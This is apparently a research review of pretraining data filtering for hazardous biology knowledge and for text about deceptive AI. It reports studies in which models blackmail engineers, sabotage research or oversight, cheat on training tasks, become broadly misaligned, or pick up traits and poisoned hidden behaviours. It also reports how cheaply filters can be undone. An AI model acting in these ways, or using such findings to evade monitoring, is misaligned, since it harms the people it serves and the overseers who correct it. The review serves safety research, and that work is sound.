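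A model can also produce a real phone number that was not in its training data. When a user asks for a plumber's number, for example, the model may make up one that belongs to a stranger, who then gets the plumber's calls. Removing numbers from the training data might make this more common, because the model would have fewer real ones to repeat. Having the chatbot look up the number in a directory, or say that it doesn't have the number, would be more useful.

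False statements can do far more damage. In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children. The story was invented, but it included his full name and some true details of his life. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reports that the Irish regulator is now handling the complaint. The complaint relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, so it matters whether an invented statement is personal data at all. Jansen says this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. A murder story given in answer to a plain question about a real man would probably appear factual.

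The accusation might not appear anywhere in the training data, so the developer may have nothing to erase or correct. Deleting accurate pages about the man could leave the model with less information about him the next time someone asks. The developer could block his name in the output, but this would also block true statements about him and about anyone else with the same name.

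## Hazardous knowledge

A laboratory paper on a dangerous virus may be accurate, openly licensed and free of personal details, so training on it violates nobody's rights. One such paper doesn't make a chatbot dangerous, because anyone able to follow it can already read it in the journal. But a model trained on thousands of them may connect findings from different laboratories and explain them to someone who could not have understood the originals. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that this kind of information could let people with only basic technical training develop weapons of mass destruction.

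The harm therefore comes from a capability that the model learns from many documents together, most of them lawful, true and useful. Deleting any one of them would change very little, as with the 500 papers on an enzyme. To prevent the capability, a developer has to remove most of the material on a subject and then test what the model can still do.

### Removing a subject

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filters that removed weapons-related biology. The last 50 billion tokens were rich in scientific papers, so that the unfiltered model would learn enough for the effect of filtering to be visible.

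A language model searched about 15,000 papers from WMDP, the set of tests on biological, chemical and cyber security, for suspicious terms, and the final list had 6,178. The strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in the last part. The weak filter did the same in the main part, but in the last part its second stage, a classifier, kept documents that looked harmless, so it deleted only 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, even with both stages in use throughout.

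The researchers preferred deleting harmless documents to missing worrying ones. In one test, the list flagged 98% of the worrying documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were worrying.

A model can beat chance on the WMDP biology questions without knowing any biology. Each question has four possible answers, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone, which left 868. In a second test, they presented each answer separately, so the model could not compare the options, and checked which one it assigned the highest probability.

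| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers presented separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either biology test. When the researchers presented the answers separately, both filtered models scored about that. They did better on multiple choice, perhaps partly because they had learned how such tests work. Neither filter clearly lowered scores on the general tests. The average fell by half a point with the strong filter and rose by almost two points with the weak one.

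### How 2.9 points became one third

Chen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. On WMDP questions, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. This is a fall of 2.9 percentage points, but they report it as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance:

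share kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. With four options, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k) / 4

An accuracy of 33.7% then means that the model can answer 11.6% of the questions without guessing, and 30.8% means that it can answer 7.7%, so about a third of its knowledge has gone. The calculation ignores partial knowledge and clues in the wording, but it is fairer than comparing the raw scores, which include lucky guesses that filtering can't remove.

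The one-third figure is imprecise because both scores are close to chance and each has a margin of 0.4 points. If the two margins are independent, the reduction could easily be anywhere from 28% to 39%. By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 42% of their model's advantage over guessing on multiple-choice questions, and their weak filter removed half of it. The comparison is rough because the models and questions were different.

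Neither team's unfiltered model had much hazardous knowledge to begin with. By contrast, an ordinary open-weight model with 14 billion parameters in *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) answered 79% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. A fall from 34% to 31% is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model that answers most of the questions correctly.

Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose, or ordinary chemistry and biology at the threshold they chose. They also found that a classifier's test score can be misleading. Their most accurate classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without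 any filtering. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents used to test the classifiers.

### Hiding words instead of deleting documents

An article about growing vegetables without soil may mention food poisoning in one sentence. A document filter must keep or delete the whole article, but a token filter can remove just that sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models had up to 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

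Researchers tested two kinds of token filter. One let the model read the medical words but did not train it to predict them. The other replaced the words with a placeholder, so the model never saw them, and this worked better. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

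These ratios exaggerate the difference in what the models know, because each improvement in prediction takes much more computing power than the last. But the largest filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on their scores in subjects less related to medicine.

Filtering also made more difference in larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters when they kept virology and filtered out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They suggest that a small model improves on a subject such as nuclear physics mostly by learning general English, which filtering doesn't remove. A larger model has already learned the English, so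 more of its improvement comes from learning physics.

The trend might not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a much more capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses, and missed passages already matter in small models. When Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, the filtered models predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model did 85% of the way through its training.

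In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used models trained on Wikipedia to compare stricter filtering with another way of dealing with passages that a filter misses. One filter deleted only the articles classified as biology, and a stricter one also deleted those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their alternative kept all the articles but let those labelled as biology change only a reserved set of parameters, which they set to zero after training. This removed more biology than either filter for the same loss on other topics, but it reduced the efficiency of training on general knowledge by about 6%. In a separate experiment, they used the method to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Unlabelled Spanish text still changed mainly the reserved parameters, which suggests that the method can partly make up for labelling mistakes.

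### What it costs to undo a filter

With an open-weight model, anyone can try to train the missing knowledge back in. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the parameters) of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times longer than models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

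One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a harmful subject. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the biology. Many companies adapt open-weight models for harmless purposes and could remove a safeguard by accident.

The protection looks weaker when measured in dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not very much, but argue that finding good data would be harder. They note that the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, even though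 WMDP is only a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

Data scarcity depends on the kind of model. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of text. Leaving out all viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins, and this difference was greater in larger models. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Most of the necessary sequences are public. The cost rose with model size, so it may become an obstacle for much larger models.

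More encouragingly, leaving only some virus families out of the training data mainly affected predictions about those families, so a model does not easily make up for the missing data by learning from other viruses. Maiwald and colleagues take this as a reason to restrict access to the most sensitive data as well as filter it.

How much more robust filtering is than later safeguards also depends on the type of filter. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much further training as undoing a standard unlearning method, while undoing the placeholder version of token filtering took 13 times as much.

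### When the user supplies the document

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented much of this, so it complements filtering. But no combination of the two held up against further training and a supplied abstract together.

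O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model with a search tool may add little danger, since its user could search for the same page. This is reasonable if the user only wants a fact, but less convincing if the user needs the model to explain and connect several papers, which is the main reason to worry about hazardous knowledge.

The experiment does not show whether a filtered model could do that. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could answer easily from the abstract, so a model could do well through reading comprehension alone. A model with little knowledge of virology might still fail to make sense of twenty difficult papers.

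### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering worked for O'Brien et al., although Maini et al. and Li et al. had found that models sometimes became safer after training on harmful text. Both of those teams had suggested that a model needs to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. To explain the difference, O'Brien et al. propose that this holds only for propensities, such as writing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests. A model can pick up propensities from many sources because they require no exact information. This is less true of precise scientific facts.

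To test this, they examined two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After further training on examples of compliance, the filtered model was only slightly safer than the unfiltered one. It was considerably less safe against one type of adversarial prompt. Circuit breaking helped both models, so a lasting safeguard was possible even though filtering had not provided one.

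This fits the hypothesis, but the experiments differ in several ways besides the one that matters:

| | Biology experiment | General-harm experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Formal training to follow instructions | No | Yes |
| Text removed | One field of science | Many kinds of toxic and harmful text |
| Measure | Correct answers to biology questions | A model's rating of how far answers complied |
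| Further training | Up to 10,000 steps | 1,218 steps |

Any of these might explain part of the contrast. The ratings also partly measured knowledge, because they depended on whether an answer would succeed as well as whether the model tried to comply. A better test would train models of the same size on two versions of one corpus, one filtered for a subject and the other for a manner of behaving, and apply both measures to each model.

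Rathi and Radford offer a possible reason for the difference. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had seen placeholders instead of medical words refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. They think this model only had to detect unfamiliar words. Document filtering worked less well, and the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A filter can't make toxicity unfamiliar in this way, because an insult can consist of words that also appear in harmless sentences.

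Adding good examples to training data has helped with toxic text and with stories about AI, so O'Brien and colleagues tried adding biology papers rewritten with false facts. Overall, this worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that the false papers taught the models enough vocabulary to exploit clues in the questions. Teaching a model different facts may therefore be harder than teaching it to behave differently, although better false papers might have worked.

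Filtering can affect a model's propensities. Filters for toxic text make pretrained models less abusive, and Tice and colleagues' filter for text about AI reduced misaligned choices. Under the hypothesis, such effects are unreliable once someone attacks the model or trains it further. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic and expect their results to extend to filtering against misalignment, but they did not test this.

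The line between the two categories is also less clear than their names suggest. A skilled virologist knows many facts but can also reason about experiments in general, an ability that may come from papers on harmless subjects. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for text about medicine, but text that doesn't mention medicine may also improve a medical capability. The evidence for filtering is therefore stronger for particular facts than for the ability to use them.

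### Costs for medicine and defence

O'Brien and colleagues checked a small random sample of the documents their weak filter had deleted. The sample included papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, an article on lung transplants and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. Other deletions were clear mistakes involving pandemic-related text, such as a news report on oil prices and a page about a cancelled basketball tournament. The researchers admit their filters probably have a high false alarm rate and expect better engineering to reduce it.

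Their general tests could easily miss the damage. They checked harmless biology with high school and college level questions, and left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the WMDP questions. The finding of no measured loss therefore doesn't cover the two subjects where a doctor or vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice one.

Even a perfectly accurate filter would remove some useful knowledge. Roland and colleagues note that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to make biological weapons. People who prepare for an outbreak or an attack have to understand the pathogens they might face, and a model without that knowledge would be less useful to them. None of these experiments tested models on real vaccine or defence work, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

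Lee and colleagues think developers should keep the hazardous knowledge and control when the model uses it. During further training, they put a marker before each hazardous sentence. They taught the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. Users never get the version with the marker. In the 14-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 79% to 18%, while average accuracy on general knowledge, biology and virology fell only from 80% to 74%. Ordinary refusal training lowered the WMDP score to 2% but also lowered the average to 48%, partly because the model refused many harmless questions.

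Their models that retained more hazardous knowledge also refused more selectively, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs. This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that a model can refuse questions on a subject it never learned, but the filtered models in that study were poor at telling one field of medicine from another. A model may be able to refuse all questions on a subject without knowing it, yet need to know the subject to tell a dangerous question about a virus from a question about its vaccine.

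Marking is only suitable for models that stay on a company's servers, because the answers remain in the parameters. Lee and colleagues do not claim that it protects against someone who has a copy of those parameters. For an open-weight model, filtering is more promising, although someone with money and the right data could reverse it.

### Access for trusted users

A model's ability to use supplied documents could help legitimate researchers as well as malicious users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train its model on filtered data, keep the removed papers in a restricted database and let the model consult them only for trusted users. The company could then withdraw a user's access or add new papers without retraining the model. However, the model might lack the background to use the papers well, whether the user is trusted or malicious.

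Rathi and Radford suggest two models instead, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for approved users. The company could make the complete model by adding the missing material to the filtered one at reasonable cost, rather than training it from scratch. Roland and colleagues put each sensitive subject into a separate module inside one model, and the company switches on only the modules a user is allowed to have. A hospital might get virology but not cybersecurity. In their experiments, this worked nearly as well as training a separate filtered model for each combination of subjects, and for five combinations it took a fifth of the computing power. They have not tested how well the separation survives post-training.

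The developer of an open-weight model could delete the sensitive modules before release, or publish a filtered model and keep the database private. A private database offers little protection if the same papers are free online, and most of these papers come from ordinary journals. Keeping the database private would be more useful for unpublished results, or for data that journals and public archives had also agreed to restrict.

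## Text that may teach a model to deceive

A developer might remove virology papers to limit what a model knows, and stories about scheming AIs to improve how it behaves. It is harder to tell which documents affect behaviour than which ones add knowledge. People also use "deception data" to mean at least four kinds of text, only some of which a careful reader could recognise.

### Four kinds of deception data

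A health website may falsely claim that a herb cures diabetes, and a model trained on many such pages may repeat the claim to a patient. The result could be serious, but the model has learned a wrong fact rather than a habit of deceiving people. A reviewer needs medical knowledge to catch the page, because it may look just like an accurate one. Even a page that denies the claim can mislead a model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations.

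Other text, such as a report of a fraud trial, a spy's memoir or *Othello*, describes people who deceive. Anyone can recognise the subject, and the text may be completely accurate. Such text makes up a good part of history and literature, so a developer who removed it all would leave large gaps in the corpus.

Text about deceptive AI includes novels, news articles and research papers on how to catch a scheming model. Most of it is easy to find by searching for terms such as "superintelligence". Because a chatbot plays the part of an AI, this text may affect its behaviour more than text about fraudsters does.

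Some text looks harmless but still passes on a bad disposition to a model trained on it. In one experiment the text consisted only of numbers, so a reviewer could read every line without finding anything to remove.

### How Tice and colleagues tested text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., January 2026) is the main experiment on discussion and fiction about AI. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, varying only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most of the text about AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary data plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

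The filter flagged any page that contained a listed term, such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "transformer", or that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the web text, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents. They preferred deleting too much to missing something, so the filter also removed a news report on a public meeting about military ethics, a podcast transcript that largely advertised a networking course, and neutral and favourable text about AI. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the filter's effect came from removing stories about bad AIs.

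To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own.

Language models wrote documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts. Each of these questions had about 2,800 documents in which the AI chose well and about as many in which it chose badly. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

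The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. "Late" means the researchers added the documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining. The last column shows results for the models after post-training, with a prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions | Matching questions after post-training |
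|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned AIs added late | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned AIs added late | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Adding documents about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining raised the rate from 45% to 51%, but only on questions with matching documents. Adding them late had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. Documents about aligned AIs worked well whether added throughout or late, but they lowered average scores on seven general tests by two to four percentage points.

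After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining surprisingly behaved better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues compare this to the finding that models trained on some 4chan text are easier to make civil later. But the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs only at the end of pretraining still behaved worse than the ordinary one, even though it was trained on about a tenth as many of these documents. The same kind of text can apparently help or harm depending on when the developer adds it.

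### Why adding text worked better than removing it

The documents about aligned AIs often describe an AI that considers a bad action, rejects it and explains why. The filtered model was trained on almost no examples of AIs, good or bad, in such situations, so it had little to draw on when a question put it in one. Tice and colleagues found some support for this in personality tests, where the filtered model's answers were closer to chance. They interpret this as a sign of poor understanding of how an AI should behave.

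Experiments at Anthropic also suggest that explanations matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave models chances to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant passed up similar chances lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

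The comparison between adding and removing is not quite fair, however, because Tice and colleagues wrote their documents to match the test situations, while their filter was a crude list of words. They also tried fiction in which AIs were good companions, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI friend, but it worked much less well than the targeted documents. A developer who added a few positive stories about AIs might therefore get little benefit.

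Filtering and adding can also be combined. Doing both gave a rate of 4% on matching questions, compared with 9% for adding alone. After post-training, the difference was only about two points, which may not justify deleting a tenth of the corpus.

### What the test questions can show

Each question has only two options, so a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The ordinary model's rate of 45% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it preferred the misaligned action on almost half the questions. A model that guessed on 60% of the questions and chose the aligned action on the rest would have a rate of 30%, about the same as the filtered model, without ever preferring a misaligned action. The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence of a bad disposition, since it only brings the model to the level of guessing. The 74% from late documents is stronger evidence,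 because guessing can't explain it.

The questions distinguish clearly good behaviour from clearly bad behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. But a model can answer well because it knows which option people consider aligned, and the second prompt shows that a model can know this and still choose the misaligned one. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic tests would give the model tools and longer tasks, which their small models could not handle.

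In March 2026, OpenAI ran such tests for *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, an older reasoning model, on 230,000 of the same documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. One version got documents about aligned AIs, another got documents about misaligned AIs, and a third got neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training.

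On the original questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In conversations, the versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly behaved about equally well, and neither did worse than the version trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents may make alignment more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily later.

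Kutasov and colleagues had more success when they wrote stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Training on both lowered the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

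They suspect that the original problem came largely from science fiction. They think that when safety training hasn't covered a situation, the model treats it as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way AI stories usually go. The model behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which fits this idea. But they did not train a model without science fiction, so the source remains a guess.

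The OpenAI and Anthropic results do not directly contradict each other, because the documents, models and later training all differed. *Model Spec Midtraining* by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gives another reason to expect some effect. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which documents they had trained on first.

That effect can be fragile. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained the model on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. When the two conflicted in testing, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter,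 that figure fell to 13%. The model could still recite the charter, and its answers still expressed a preference for rules over profit.

### Narrow bad examples and broad bad behaviour

A model can also pick up a bad disposition from text that mentions neither AI nor deception. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

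In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they produced 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, and correct answers did not have this effect.

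False statements can do more than teach a model wrong facts, at least when they appear as an assistant's answers. This is probably because the model has already learned to imitate various characters during pretraining. Wang and colleagues separated the model's internal activity into features and found one, which they call a toxic persona, that was most active on text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. If this explanation is right, training on wrong answers makes the model more likely to act like the kind of character who would give them.

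It may also be easier for a model to become bad in general than to learn one bad habit. Soligo and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that general misalignment fits the training examples better and is more stable. They had to add a penalty to the training procedure to confine the bad behaviour to one subject.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect in open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four such models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 1% after fine-tuning on good advice. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B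 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and also lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. It can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 harmless examples to restore the model trained on insecure code. When they trained a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

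Vetter and colleagues also tried to find where the bad characters came from. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind the misbehaviour, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these stories did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. The format or the machine-written phrasing therefore matters as well as the subject, and a filter that removes stories about villains may remove the less harmful version.

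Good documents in pretraining don't protect a model against these examples. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. All of them became misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. Documents that target how a model generalises from bad examples may work better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. They eliminated it by adding documents that broke the link between that kind of cheating and bad behaviour in general.

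### Traits passed on through numbers

An expert could spot bad medical advice or insecure code, but would see nothing wrong with the training data in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes became obsessed with cats too, and might begin an answer about its favourite animal with "Purrfect!"

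*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that subliminal learning appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If this is right, subliminal learning may be a much smaller problem in pretraining, which changes all the parameters. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation on the GPT models.

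Knowing which model wrote text of this kind is more useful than knowing what the text says. Because reading samples would add little, a developer who buys artificial training data could ask for a record of the model and prompts that produced it, much as a careful developer records the licence of a novel.

Two results from late 2026 make it harder to judge training data by its content alone. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* by Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* by Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that when someone has poisoned data to plant a hidden behaviour, diluting it with clean data can strengthen the effect. Dilution can help to protect personal data, but it may backfire with poisoned data.

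### Reasons to keep text about deception

A model needs some idea of deception to recognise it. If a pensioner asks whether a letter from her bank is genuine, a model that has learned from many accounts of fraud is more likely to notice the warning signs. Developers also use models to check the work of other models, and a checker trained without any examples of an AI hiding its aims might overlook one. Models trained on more toxic text are better at recognising toxicity, so the same may be true of deception. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments on text about AI measured how models behave, not how well they detect deception in others.

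Researchers publish descriptions of how an AI might deceive its makers so that other researchers, regulators and the public can prepare. Asking them to stop so that future models don't learn from these descriptions would make it harder for people to find and fix the problem. A developer can instead remove the descriptions from its own training data and leave them online for people to read.

A student who asks a chatbot to explain a paper on scheming would get a worse answer if text on the subject had been filtered out of the model's training data. Tice and colleagues found that filtering lowered average scores on general tests by only about one percentage point, but these tests covered subjects such as mathematics and everyday facts, not AI safety.

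The case for keeping all training data is weaker when the text would help a model avoid detection. Tice and colleagues cite detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. A model could use these to infer when someone is watching. They suggest adding good examples, putting existing stories about bad AIs in a better context, and filtering out only the most harmful material.

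### Knowledge or propensity?

These results test O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis that filtering can keep out knowledge but does not reliably prevent a propensity. The strongest support comes from training the models further. O'Brien's filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing biology, but the model without text about AI became misaligned after training on bad advice in a single field. The bad advice did not need to replace any deleted stories, because a model can form a bad disposition from many different materials.

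The charter experiment also supports the distinction. Baines and colleagues changed what their model did while barely changing what it knew and said about the rules, so a test of its knowledge would have missed the change in behavior.

Some evidence goes against a strict version of the hypothesis. Tice and colleagues found that filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices and that some of the difference survived post-training. When they then trained the models further on harmless coding and multiple-choice questions, the rates stayed roughly the same. Filtering may therefore change how a model tends to behave in ordinary use but fail when later training works against it.

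It is also uncertain how much of this was a propensity. The documents about aligned AIs may have taught the models a fact about which action people expect a good AI to take. This would explain why the effect was large on multiple-choice questions and faded in OpenAI's tests of conversations and agents. It would not easily explain why the documents in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments reduced blackmail, since in that test the model had to act rather than choose from a list. A clearer test would give the filtered and unfiltered models the same realistic tasks and separately ask them which action a good AI would take.

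## What published data policies group together and what they separate

The argument against a shared label for risky data assumes that developers group such data together when they make decisions about it or report on it. Outsiders can rarely check the decisions, but they can now check the reporting for many models because EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

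### One paragraph about Beam

Reflection AI covers deduplication, sexual content and personal data in one paragraph on Beam's safety filtering. It gives no threshold for these steps, no count of what they removed and no test of what they changed. It reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that figure is for the finished model, so it combines any effect of filtering with the effect of post-training.

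The paragraph mentions neither hazardous knowledge nor text about deceptive AI. This is a notable gap for an open-weight model because users can fairly easily remove safeguards added later. Reflection AI adds that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", which suggests it considers the present approach too general.

Other parts of the same report are more specific. Reflection AI tested the finished model separately for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, and it has separate policies on child safety. The report's data chapter also lists deduplication, next to the removal of test questions from the corpus. Developers usually deduplicate to avoid wasting computing power, so this was probably a routine step that Reflection AI also counted as a safety measure.

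### What 55 reports disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey covers more developers. They took most of their 55 reports from six public rankings of models and sorted the methods they found into eight groups. Some developers used only trusted sources, or chose pages by rules such as how many Reddit upvotes a link had. Others kept pages that resembled good writing, or removed pages with a toxicity classifier, a word list or a list of banned sites. A few involved people in choosing or labelling data. The last group, "safety policy", covers developers who relied on their own assessment of what was harmful.

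The survey's table of methods allows a rough count of developers who filter out harmful text, though the survey gives no overall share. The table has 37 entries, mostly one per family of models. Ten of them, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, are listed under "not mentioned", and another 14 are listed only under trusted sources, selection rules or writing quality. The other 13, about a third, are listed with a method aimed at harmful content. One of these is Llama 3, whose developers detected toxic text without removing it and used the information later in training.

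Stranisci and Hardmeier use "harmful" only for text that may hurt groups vulnerable to discrimination. They searched the reports for words such as "toxic", "bias" and "hate", but not for "copyright", "privacy" or "weapon". A developer with a careful policy on pirated books but none on slurs might therefore count as having no strategy. The survey is good evidence that developers describe toxicity filters vaguely, but it can't show how often they treat all five kinds of data alike.

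Some of the vague descriptions combine different aims. Google's report on its Gemma models, which Stranisci and Hardmeier quote, mentions filters that remove "harmful or low-quality content". A reader can't tell from this whether a deleted page called for violence or was just badly written.

The choice of filter also affects which people are still mentioned in the data. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to English pages from Common Crawl and counted mentions of people who have an entry in Wikidata, a public database. They grouped these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

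| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
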